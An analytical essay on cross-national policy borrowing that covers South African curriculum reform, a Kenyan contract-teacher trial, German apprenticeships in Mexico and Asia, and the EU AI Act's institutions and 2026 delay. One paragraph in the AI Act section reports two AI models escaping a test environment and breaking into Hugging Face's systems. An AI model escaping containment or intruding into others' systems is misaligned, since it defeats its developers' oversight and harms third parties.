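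Jansen's explanation was that the ministry was under political attack for having changed little and needed a change it could point to. None of the officials he interviewed thought schools should start so soon, yet all were working to meet a January 1998 deadline that the department had called "absolutely non-negotiable". This is Phillips and Ochs's decision stage at its least promising, because the government committed to a date before it knew whether schools could meet it.

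Jansen later described hostile reactions to the paper. In *The enduring legacy of OBE* (2010), he recalled that a group of politically powerful people came to his office in late 1998 to threaten him. In the Mail & Guardian's *How to undo the damage?* (2008), he described a senior trade unionist who expressed agreement in private, then went up to the platform and attacked him. We have only Jansen's word for both stories, but they suggest that when a policy serves as a symbol, people who notice practical faults in it may keep quiet for fear of seeming to oppose what it stands for.

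### The official review of 2000

In February 2000 a new education minister, Kader Asmal, appointed a committee to review the curriculum, which had by then reached four grades. The committee's findings are a fair test of much of what Jansen had said.

| Jansen's prediction | The committee's finding |
|---|---|
| The language would be too complex for teachers | Nearly everyone complained about the terminology |
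| Teachers would not have the training they needed | Training was poor and dwelt on terminology, and some district trainers did not understand the curriculum themselves |
| Assessment and paperwork would grow | Assessment took up so much time that little was left for lessons |
| Content would suffer | Subjects such as history and geography had gone, and some officials admitted that the curriculum had played down content |
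| Schools would lack the means to carry it out | Many schools were short of books, pencils and space, and the timetable was unrealistic |
| The model was wrong in principle | Outside the committee's brief, though most people who knew the model supported its principles |

Almost all of Jansen's practical objections were correct. The minister had asked the committee to review Curriculum 2005, not outcomes-based education itself, so it could not settle Jansen's objections of principle. The committee had only three months and did not measure what pupils had learned. It worked mostly from interviews, written submissions and earlier studies, some of which it thought poor. The review is therefore good evidence that schools could not carry out the policy as intended, but it cannot reliably show whether children learned less than they would have under the old syllabuses.

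The committee recommended a simpler curriculum, still based on outcomes, and the government issued a revised version in 2002. By then the borrowed idea had strong local defenders. *The politics of curriculum review and revision in South Africa* describes how teacher unions insisted on keeping outcomes-based education as the foundation, while also demanding a curriculum that schools could use. The policy lasted twelve years, according to *Jonathan Jansen and the curriculum debate in South Africa*. From 2012 the government phased in the Curriculum and Assessment Policy Statements, which specify what teachers should cover in each subject and term. This restored much of what the reformers had thrown out.

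### What its defenders say

Spady argued in the Mail & Guardian's *OBE lessons from SA* (2008) that South Africa had never tried real outcomes-based education. He gave at least seven reasons, the first being that the 1997 policy contained no clear set of outcomes. He may be right about the documents, but his defence makes the design look less suitable for borrowing, as does Boylan's similar defence of mastery teaching in England. If a policy works only when a country carries out every part of it, a government needs to know whether it can do that before borrowing the policy.

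A better defence is that the government could not leave apartheid's curriculum in place for ten years while it retrained 300,000 teachers. Many teachers told the review committee that the new curriculum's language frustrated them, but that they were committed to it because it stood for change. One organisation said it had given teachers of the youngest children new energy. Active learning and critical thinking also had a long history in South Africa's own alternative schools. These are strong reasons for changing the curriculum quickly, but weaker reasons for choosing one that required so much of teachers, when a new syllabus with good textbooks might have marked the break with apartheid just as clearly.

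In 2010 Jansen compared the curriculum's effects on children to a health disaster that would have horrified people if they could have seen it. Nobody has produced evidence of harm on that scale. Primary pupils' results in international tests have improved under democracy, according to *Basic Education Policy in South Africa* (2025), but so many education policies changed in those years that the improvement can't be used to judge the curriculum.

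The failure is hard to explain for the same reason. Weak training, the rush to start, cuts in teaching posts and a shortage of books could each have made a good curriculum fail. Or the curriculum itself may have been bad, with faults that showed sooner in poor schools. Better-resourced schools complained about the paperwork but coped. This suggests that resources mattered, although those schools had other advantages too. The policy was national from the start, so researchers cannot compare the schools that used it with similar schools that did not.

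### One contract, two employers

A government that takes over a small, closely supervised programme has much the same problem as one that adopts a policy from another country. Researchers were able to study this problem in Kenya with a randomised trial, although the case is not strictly policy borrowing, since most of the evidence for the contract-teacher scheme came from within the country.

Contract teachers are extra teachers hired for a fixed term at much lower pay than civil servants. In theory they work harder because the school will renew their contracts only if it is satisfied with them. In 2009 a civil-service teacher in Kenya earned about $261 a month and a teacher paid by parents about $56. The education ministry soon reported a shortage of 61,000 teachers. Trials in western Kenya and in India had found that contract teachers raised pupils' scores, and the government announced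 a national programme.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested the programme in 192 government primary schools across all eight provinces. They sorted the schools into matched groups of three and randomly assigned one school in each group to a programme run by the government, one to a programme run by World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity, and one to receive no contract teacher. Each school in the programme could hire one trained teacher for $67 or $121 a month, on the same terms whether the government or World Vision ran it. The teachers started in June 2010, and the team tested pupils in English and mathematics in October 2011.

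| Effect on test scores, in standard deviations | Charity | Government | Gap | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 scores alone | +0.15 | +0.12 | 0.03 | −0.20 to +0.26 |
| Adjusted for each school's 2009 average | +0.18 | +0.02 | 0.16 | −0.02 to +0.35 |
| Change within each school since 2009 | +0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 | +0.01 to +0.38 |

Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures, in which pupils gained when the charity ran the programme but not when the government did. By chance, the government's schools had started about a tenth of a standard deviation ahead of the charity's. Without an adjustment for that lead, as in the first row, the government's programme looks nearly as good. Adjusting for it is sensible and common practice, and the researchers found no sign of tampering with the random draw. Still, the gap depends heavily on the adjustment, 16 schools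 had no 2009 scores to adjust for, and even in the third row the interval only just excludes zero. The finding is probably right, but it is less certain than simply saying that the charity succeeded and the government failed would suggest.

### Why the government's teachers did worse

Smaller classes cannot explain the gap, because class sizes fell by only about 10% in the schools with a contract teacher, and by a similar amount under either employer. The government's recruits also had more education than the charity's, so the gap was not due to weaker qualifications. Two thirds of the government's recruits were friends or relatives of existing teachers or committee members, compared with 37% of the charity's, but pupils of teachers with these ties made no less progress.

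The government did manage the programme less well than the charity. Its schools were less likely to receive a monitoring visit, and they had a contract teacher in post for 11.6 of the 17 months, compared with 13.0 in the charity's schools. The government paid salaries three months late on average, and the charity two. Longer delays were associated with smaller gains, and Bold and colleagues calculate that one extra month of delay could account for a third of the gap.

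They attribute about half of it to politics. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the ministry gave in to outside political pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country without waiting for the results. The national teachers' union sued and called a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent posts. The deal did not cover the teachers in the trial. But 38% of the trial teachers employed by the government said the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of those employed by the charity, and the researchers think many came to expect a permanent job however well they taught. Pupils gained less where the government's teachers had contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000, but neither made a difference in the charity's schools.

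This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the test scores. It comes largely from interviews with 111 teachers, and the researchers did not randomly assign which of them met a union official, so the schools that the union visited may have differed in other ways.

The trial also gives some reason to think the government could have done better. The researchers randomly varied the pay, who did the hiring, and whether the school's committee of parents and staff was trained to supervise the teacher. Where the government ran the programme, pupils gained most when officials did the hiring, pay was high and the committee had been trained. The gain was 0.53 standard deviations, but only four schools had that combination, so it could easily be due to chance. For the national programme, the ministry dropped the committee training and made the contracts non-renewable. The version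 in the trial closest to this one had the worst results, although it too was tried in only four schools.

### How far the Kenyan result reaches

Random assignment rules out many of the rival explanations that remain possible in the South African case. The schools in the two programmes differed only by chance and the contracts were identical, so the gap in scores, if it is real, came from who ran the programme, including everything that went with the employer, from late pay to teachers' beliefs about their future. The trial does not show how a government would do with a small scheme that no union opposed, because this government was expanding nationally at the same time. It also did not measure what the 18,000 teachers achieved.

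The Kenyan study also compares just one ministry with one charity. An earlier version of the paper, *Scaling Up What Works* by Kimenyi, Mwabu and Ng'ang'a (2013), attributed the lost gains to "weak public institutions", but the 2018 paper warns against applying the result to the whole Kenyan government, let alone to governments elsewhere. In the Indian trial, schools used their contract teachers much as they liked, which Bold and colleagues consider closer to the Kenyan government's programme than to the charity's. Pupils there still gained about 0.15 standard deviations.

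Kenya's government has also run a successful national deworming campaign, inspired largely by an earlier trial. A deworming tablet works no matter who hands it out, as long as the child swallows it, but a fixed-term contract affects teaching only if the teacher believes the employer will enforce it. Policies that work only if people expect enforcement are much riskier to borrow. They include most rules on AI, which a firm has little reason to follow in a country with no regulator to check.

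## German apprenticeships in other countries

Germany's apprenticeship system needs firms, vocational schools, unions, employers' associations and chambers of commerce to all do their part, unlike Kenya's contract-teacher scheme, which depended on one employer at a time. Other governments have tried for decades to copy the German system, often with German advice and money, hoping to train more skilled workers and reduce youth unemployment.

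A school-leaver in Germany who wants to become an electrician or a bank clerk first finds a firm and signs a training contract with it. The firm pays the apprentice an allowance and teaches the job for three or four days a week, and a state vocational school teaches the theory on the other days. Germans call the system "dual" because apprentices learn in two places. It covers more than 320 occupations, and most apprenticeships last three or three and a half years.

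Employers' associations and unions agree on what every apprentice in an occupation has to learn, and the federal government issues the result as a regulation. The local chamber, rather than the firm, examines the apprentices, using examiners from employers, employees and vocational schools. A chamber is a self-governing body of businesses, and German law requires firms to belong to one whether or not they train anybody. The chamber also registers training contracts and checks that firms are fit to train. A bank in Munich can therefore trust a certificate that an apprentice earned in Hamburg.

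### Why firms pay for training that a rival could use

A certificate that every employer trusts also makes it easier for the apprentice to leave. A firm may spend three years training an electrician and then lose them to a competitor that spent nothing. Economists call this poaching, and if firms fear it enough, none of them will train apprentices.

Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, BIBB (2026), surveyed 3,207 firms that train apprentices about their costs in the 2022/23 training year, including the apprentice's pay, materials and the trainers' time. BIBB compared these costs with the value of the apprentice's work, measured as what the firm would have paid other employees to do it.

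| Three-year apprenticeship | Cost to the firm | Value of the apprentice's work | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | €27,250 | €15,433 | €11,818 |
| Second year | €26,339 | €18,764 | €7,575 |
| Third year | €27,623 | €24,089 | €3,534 |
| All three years | €81,212 | €58,286 | €22,927 |

The firm is thus about €23,000 out of pocket when the apprentice qualifies, and it needs the apprentice to stay to get the money back. A firm that keeps its apprentice avoids recruiting a skilled worker from outside, which costs €13,689 on average, mostly because the newcomer needs training and works slowly in the first months. Suppose an apprentice who stays is worth €40,000 to the firm over the following years, made up of the €13,689 and an invented €26,311 for work worth more than the wage. Suppose also that an apprentice who leaves does so at once and brings the firm nothing.

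| Chance that the apprentice stays | Expected later gain | Gain minus training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | €32,000 | +€9,073 |
| 62% | €24,800 | +€1,873 |
| 45% | €18,000 | −€4,927 |
| 30% | €12,000 | −€10,927 |

Training pays in this example only if the chance that the apprentice stays is above 57%. A rival that hires the apprentice pays the recruitment cost but not the €22,927, so it could offer about €9,000 in extra pay and still spend less than by training someone itself.

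In the German survey, 62% of former apprentices were still at the firm that trained them a year after qualifying, 45% after three years and 36% after five. Those who leave after three years have already repaid part of their training, so real firms do somewhat better than the example suggests. Wage agreements between unions and employers' associations also help by narrowing the pay differences that tempt people to move. About 26% of German apprentices do work worth more than their training costs, so their firms don't lose money on the training even if they leave. In Switzerland, which has a similar system, EHB (2025), the federal university for vocational education, put the share at roughly 71%.

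Firms vary widely around these averages. Half of German firms spend less than €5,700 on recruiting a skilled worker, so many save far less than the example assumes. The estimated value of the apprentices' work also rests partly on the firms' own estimates. Germany has not entirely solved the poaching problem either, since only 18.9% of firms trained apprentices in 2022, down from 24.1% in 2007. Some firms that don't train apprentices may be relying on their competitors' training, although 43% of non-training firms told BIBB that they expected no need for workers with that training.

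### Mexico's dual model

Research on exporting the German apprenticeship system is discouraging. Li and Pilz (2021), in *International transfer of vocational education and training*, reviewed work in English and German from several disciplines. They reported general agreement that a country can never transfer a policy directly from another country, and that moving even single elements causes problems, though they did not count attempts and successes. In Egypt, the German-backed Mubarak-Kohl Initiative showed that firms and schools could train young people together, but quality fell after the German advisers withdrew.

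Mexico has been trying German-style apprenticeships for longer than most countries. Siemens in Guadalajara and Volkswagen in Puebla have trained their own workers since the 1970s, according to *Vocational education and training in Mexico*, an article in a German training journal. CONALEP, a national network of technical colleges, ran small dual programmes in the 1990s and revived them in one state at the end of 2008, after finding that the earlier graduates had all got suitable jobs. In 2013 the government began a national pilot in 11 states, partly with German money, and in 2015 it extended the pilot to other types of college. Vanderhoven (2024) traces this history in *A global policy in local context/a local policy in global context* and notes that the programme, originally the Mexican Model of Dual Training, is now the Dual System of Education.

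Students in the Mexican programme typically spend their first year at college and then train mainly in a company, but they remain students throughout. The contract is between the college and the company, and few companies pay the trainees, though some trainees receive a state scholarship. This arrangement makes poaching much less of a worry for the company. In Germany, pay and benefits for apprentices come to €15,808 a year, about 60% of what firms spend on training. Without that expense, a German firm would make a profit of roughly €7,700 a year on the average apprentice. Mexican costs are different, but the incentive is probably similar, and a company that gets free labour has less reason to train well. Vanderhoven, who interviewed 16 trainees in the state of Coahuila three times each between 2020 and 2022, warns of exploitative practices and unequal treatment.

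Mexico's education ministry coordinates the programme. *Third time is the charm?* (2024), a study based on official documents and 40 interviews, reports that unions and the ministries of labour and the economy were "notably absent" when it took shape. The study attributes this to the model serving the government and organised business, both Mexican and foreign. Business chambers took part mainly to promote the programme and persuade companies to join. Under President López Obrador, the government also allowed organisations that belong to no chamber to take trainees. This gave students more places to choose from, but the change would make little sense in Germany, where the chamber checks the firm and examines the apprentice.

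In Mexico, the result is a collection of local schemes. *Latest developments and conditions for success in the implementation and realisation*, by Fuchs, Pilz and colleagues, draws on 110 interviews conducted between 2019 and 2022 with companies, colleges, public bodies and German-speaking organisations there. An interviewee from a German organisation complained of "26 different dual models" because "everyone does what they feel like". At some colleges, students spend half of each day in a company, while at others they go for a few weeks. An employer who sees "dual training" on a job application therefore can't tell from the phrase what the applicant has learned.

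Wiemann and Fuchs (2018), in *The export of Germany's "secret of success" dual technical VET*, took a more favourable view, finding that dual training was changing how Mexico produces skilled workers and helping industry move towards more demanding work. The programme began small. An early evaluation by the University of Glasgow and Tecnológico de Monterrey put enrolment since June 2013 at just over 5,000, with about 2,000 graduates. The evaluators followed only 25 of them, too few to show whether dual trainees do better than similar students who stay in college. GIZ, Germany's development agency, later set a target of 30,000 trainees by 2022.

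Mexico has since tried to provide some of the missing coordination. A national steering committee has operated since 2022, according to GIZ's *Supporting the dual vocational training system in Mexico*, which describes a German aid project running until 2026. But Mexico Business News' *Dual Education Challenges in Mexico* lists familiar weaknesses, including a lack of standards, poor enforcement, little coordination and few reasons for companies to take part.

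### German companies in China, India and Mexico

Li and Pilz cite a research project, in which Pilz took part, on German companies in China, India and Mexico. Only some of the larger companies offered German-style training, and only to a few specialists, even though German manufacturers should be the most likely to take the system abroad. Their managers know how it works, and head office could lend them trainers.

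The researchers held 149 interviews with managers and training experts in and around Shanghai, in Mumbai, Pune and Bangalore, and in central Mexico. The interviews covered 86 manufacturing companies that were wholly or largely German-owned. In all three countries, most production workers learned as they would have in a local company, by watching a colleague do one task and then trying it. For skilled maintenance or quality control, the German companies often poached experienced workers from other employers.

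Some companies mixed German and local methods. In China, trainees often spent two years at a vocational school and a third year in the company, under a curriculum set by the education ministry. The German manager of a chemical plant said his trainees got no certificate from the company because "they could otherwise take that certificate to other employers". A firm in Germany cannot withhold the certificate, because the chamber issues it. In India, small engineering companies moved new workers between jobs for up to two years and did not use a school. In Mexico, the researchers found that employers and unions took some part in curricula and examinations. This is hard to reconcile with the absence of unions in *Third time is the charm?*, unless unions had more say locally than in the national design.

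Missing institutions are only part of the explanation. Many of the plants did simple, repetitive work and had little use for workers with three years of broad training. Head offices rarely insisted on such training either. A training coordinator at one head office said, "We want to be pulled, rather than to push." The researchers had expected local conditions to be almost impossible to overcome, but concluded that companies could often work around them and did not always want to. They studied only companies that agreed to be interviewed, so the findings do not establish how common each approach is. The findings do suggest that few firms might want apprentices even if a government set up perfect chambers.

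### The parts that travel

An exporter of German training could fairly object that this standard is too strict, since no country needs a replica of the German system and parts of it have clearly worked elsewhere. Volkswagen, BMW and Siemens have all run recognisably German training in North America. Mercedes-Benz introduced it at a plant in Alabama, though with so many local changes that the researcher who studied it preferred to call it a "transformation" rather than a "transfer". A group of German companies in the United States also set up a joint programme that overcame local obstacles. Dieter Euler, whom Li and Pilz cite, divided the dual system into eleven elements from which a borrower could choose.

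In each of these successes, one company or a small group wanted the skilled workers, paid for the training and could supply the trainers and standards itself. It did not need its competitors to train as well, or the whole country to recognise its certificate. Large companies can also cope with losing a few trainees. In Germany, firms with at least 500 employees still have 82% of their former apprentices a year after they qualify, compared with 51% at firms with fewer than ten. In an evaluation of 25 German aid projects in vocational training, those with limited aims likewise lasted better than those meant to change a system at several levels.

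The objection is therefore right about single-firm schemes, but such schemes don't do what governments want from the dual system, which is to train large numbers of young people at firms of every size. A small workshop has no training centre, and its owner cannot write a curriculum or run an examination. In Germany it can rely on the chamber and the national standards. The manager of a German machine builder in India described working without that support: "Unfortunately, all the companies are on their own."

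Governments can also import a part of a foreign training system that achieves very little. More than 100 countries have introduced national qualifications frameworks, which sort certificates into levels so that employers can compare them. Li and Pilz report little evidence that these frameworks have succeeded, and they attribute this partly to employers and colleges having too small a role in them. A ministry can publish a framework by itself, but it cannot make employers use it when they hire. This looks a lot like isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the form of an institution without its function.

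### Bodies that the law takes for granted

A government that translated Germany's Vocational Training Act word for word would get a law that assigns many tasks to the chambers. In trade and industry, a separate statute of 1956 governs the chambers and requires firms to join them, and many of the chambers date from the nineteenth century. The unions and employers' associations that negotiate the standards are private organisations. German legislators did not need to create any of these bodies because they already existed, so a foreign reader of the Act could easily miss how much work they do.

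An AI law can have the same gap. It may require a company to meet an agreed technical standard or have its product checked by an approved assessor. The EU AI Act relies on Europe's standards bodies and assessors for this. Another country's parliament can copy the requirement quickly, but experts still have to write the standard, and somebody has to pay for their time and for the assessors' training. If the country has no such bodies, its ministry can take over the work, as Mexico's education ministry did, or leave it to the largest companies, which have the staff to write standards themselves. The country could also accept a foreign assessor's certificate for a piece of software. That option is rarely open to a country copying apprenticeships, because examiners have to watch apprentices work in person.

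## The EU AI Act and the institutions it depends on

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Like Germany's training law, it leaves much of the work to outside bodies, but many of these did not yet exist or had never dealt with AI. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's heaviest duties because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready.

The AI Act's design comes from EU product safety law. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated goods such as toys and machines by setting broad safety requirements in law and leaving private standards bodies to work out the technical detail. The manufacturer checks the product, puts a CE mark on it and sells it, and government inspectors can order an unsafe one off the market. The AI Act extends this method to software used to judge people. In a sense the EU borrowed a policy from itself, but checking a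 ranking of job applicants for unfairness is much harder than checking a toy for sharp edges.

### What the Act covers

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public summary of the law, lists nine banned uses of AI. They include social scoring, indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

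High-risk systems are legal but subject to the most requirements. A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check.

Transparency duties apply more widely. A chatbot must tell people they are talking to a machine, and software that generates pictures, sound or text must mark its output in a way other software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, gives the example of a shop whose cameras read customers' emotions to choose advertisements for them, which must put up a notice.

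The Act also regulates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on. Developers of these models must document them and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful ones must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. These rules target frontier developers, whereas the high-risk duties target particular uses of AI, and a borrower can copy either set without the other.

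For AI systems, the Act places most duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system or puts it on the market, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A deployer can become a provider by selling the system under its own name or by changing it substantially. The split makes sense because the provider knows how the system works and the deployer knows whom it affects. Under this split, a country that imports most of its AI will have many deployers to supervise and few providers that its regulators can easily reach.

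### One hiring tool from design to use

Suppose a company in Lisbon develops a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant out of 100 and shows the employer the best twenty. A supermarket chain in Warsaw wants to buy it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the whole Act with the recent changes marked. Under that text, the company and the supermarket chain must do the following if the tool goes on sale after 2 December 2027.

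The company first classifies the tool. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses, but systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into a common format, are exempt. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption, and scoring applicants is profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must still write down its reasons and register the system.

Next, the company has to work out how the tool could do harm and reduce the risk. It might find that the tool marks people down for gaps in their employment, which would disadvantage women who had taken time off to raise children. It has to check its training data for such bias. If no other data will do, it may use sensitive information such as applicants' ethnicity for this check, but must delete it afterwards. The company must also write technical documentation and instructions, make the tool keep automatic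 logs, test its accuracy and security, and design it so that a person can overrule it. It needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for doing all this consistently.

The next step is the conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets legal requirements before sale. For a hiring tool, the company does this itself, and no outside inspector has to see the software before it is sold. Outside assessors are involved only for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need an outside check, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act. If the company decides that its tool passes, it signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database.

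For its part, the supermarket must follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the tool. A city council would also have to assess the tool's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft form for that assessment and asked for comments by 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

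After the sale, the company must keep collecting information on how the tool performs and report serious incidents, which can include breaches of discrimination law. A rejected applicant can complain to a national authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that these authorities can obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

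The Act makes a large exception for older systems. A company that puts a tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting these requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early. Nobody yet knows how regulators will treat software that changes a little every week. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

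### The bodies outside the Act

Nearly every step depends on somebody other than the company and the supermarket.

| What the Act relies on | Who provides it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed technical requirements | CEN and CENELEC, Europe's standards bodies | One high-risk standard published |
| Outside checks of some systems | Approved assessment bodies | Existing product assessors may do some of this work but must apply for approval under the Act by January 2028 |
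| Inspections and complaints | National authorities | Nine of 27 countries had designated both required kinds by June |
| Limits on the use of applicants' data | Data protection law and its regulators | In force since 2018 |
| Review of fines and searches | National courts and the EU's Court of Justice | Long established |
| Supervision of general-purpose models | The AI Office, part of the Commission | Full powers since August |

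The standards matter because the Act gives almost no numbers. It requires the Lisbon company to make its tool appropriately accurate and to deal with bias, but doesn't specify how large a difference in scores between men and women is acceptable, or how to measure it. A harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, provides methods for answering these questions. A company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming it has met the corresponding requirement. Without a standard, each company has to devise its own test and hope the authority accepts it.

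The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write the high-risk standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. It will help the Lisbon company organise its paperwork, but the other standards are still in development. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, which is useful but does not give them the presumption of conformity.

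Most member states were also late in designating their national authorities. Each had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside assessors. When the Future of Life Institute last updated its count, on 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 member states had designated both. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and six had nothing. Portugal and Poland were in the middle group, so the Lisbon company and the Warsaw supermarket would each have had trouble finding out who would inspect them.

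Germany has since left that group. Its Federal Network Agency became responsible for supervising AI systems when a new law took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. If nothing else had changed, the nine countries would now be ten. Denmark's status is unclear. The institute counts it among the nine because of a law in force since August 2025, but *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, an August 2026 report in the Danish newspaper B.T., stated that the country had not yet designated a national supervisor. Perhaps the 2025 law covers only some of the Act's rules.

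Other counts differ because they measure different things. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight countries in March, and the Commission's own copy showed three of the eight as still awaiting final adoption. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, concluded that member states had complied with the deadline. The figure of around 2,000 probably includes many existing inspectorates, regardless of whether they have any AI expertise. The institute's count is the most useful because it is based on each country's laws and decrees.

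Designating an authority also doesn't show how many people a country has hired who could read a hiring tool's source code. Cyprus gave the whole job to its communications commissioner, while Ireland divided inspection among 15 existing bodies. Hungary chose a government minister, which seems to conflict with the Act's requirement that authorities be independent. All 27 countries did name the authorities that protect fundamental rights, mostly by listing bodies they already had, such as ombudsmen and data protection regulators.

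The AI Office has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models and restrict their sale, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit using these powers had 36 staff, a small team to check the work of some of the world's richest companies. The 2026 amendments will also give the Office more work than legislators first planned, because they put it in charge of many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. If a model developer sold its own hiring tool, for example, the AI Office would usually supervise it instead of a national authority.

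In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response. A group of civil-society organisations wants the Commission to also build the capacity to verify what developers report. They have a good case, because without that capacity the Commission has to rely on developers to answer honestly.

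Data protection law is the easiest of these supports to overlook. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits the use of sensitive personal data. The AI Act provision that lets the Lisbon company check for ethnic bias is an exception to that prohibition. A country with no privacy law that copied the provision would be copying an exception to a rule it does not have.

### The Digital Omnibus

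In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would start once standards and guidance were available, or at the latest in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred to make those two dates fixed start dates.

Parliament voted for the final text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the Council followed on 29 June. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties for hiring tools would have begun. The preamble attributes the delay to the late standards and the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities".

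| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus | Do they apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
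| Notices for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale | Yes |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No |

The Omnibus also changed what some rules require. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient. Machinery has moved from the Act's main high-risk regime to machinery safety law, which the Commission has to update to match. More medium-sized companies can use simplified paperwork. The regulation requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff but leaves funding to the ordinary budget.

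The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay does not change those demands. She is right about the hiring tool, whose provider will have to do much the same work in 2027 as it would have done in 2026. But "cosmetic" goes too far for an amendment that added a new ban and took machinery out of the main regime.

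Delaying the duties could also be sensible, if CEN and CENELEC use the extra time well. They took more than three years to produce the first standard and have about a year left before the duties for listed uses begin. Because the dates are now fixed, those duties will apply whether or not the other standards are ready, unless the EU amends the Act again. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported in October that the Commission was also facing criticism within the EU over its pace and resources in enforcing the parts of the Act already in force.

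### What the delay means for countries that copied the Act

A country that copied the 2024 text, including its dates, would now require more of its own companies than the EU requires of European ones. A bank there would have to check its loan software against requirements that banks in Paris don't have to meet until December 2027, and without the standards whose absence is the reason the EU postponed them. The country could amend its dates, but it would also have to decide whether to follow the EU's changes on machinery, staff training and smaller companies. If it did nothing, the two laws would slowly diverge, and companies would lose one benefit of copying, having only one set of rules to learn.

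The more serious problem is that the Act's high-risk procedure has no results to study yet. England could at least study schools in Shanghai that had used the teaching method for years. No company in the EU has yet had to put a hiring tool through the procedure, so nobody knows what it costs, whether it reduces discrimination or how often companies wrongly pass their own products. A country that copied the procedure now might well be the first to test it.

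Borrowers can learn from the delay which rules are easier to adopt. The first eight bans and the notice requirements for chatbots and deepfakes started on time. A company can tell users that they are talking to a machine without waiting for a committee to define how. Bans and notices still need someone to enforce them, and the boundaries of a ban can be hard to draw, but both need much less preparation than the high-risk duties. A ministry with only a few lawyers could reasonably start with them and leave the high-risk duties until the European standards are finished.

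### The precedent of the GDPR

Many people expected the AI Act to spread because the GDPR had. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". It can happen because legislatures copy the rules (the de jure effect) or because firms find it simpler to apply them everywhere (the de facto effect). Privacy law became the standard example of both. Graham Greenleaf, a legal scholar, counted 132 countries with a data privacy law at the start of 2019 and 172 by early 2025. Many of the newer laws resemble the GDPR, for example in giving individuals the right to see and correct their data and in having an authority to supervise companies.

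Governments had a practical reason to copy European privacy law. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a country once the Commission has judged that country's protection adequate, which is valuable to countries with call centres or software firms that serve European customers. Japan received such a decision in 2019 and South Korea in 2021. Fewer than twenty countries and territories have one, so most of the countries that copied the law do not.

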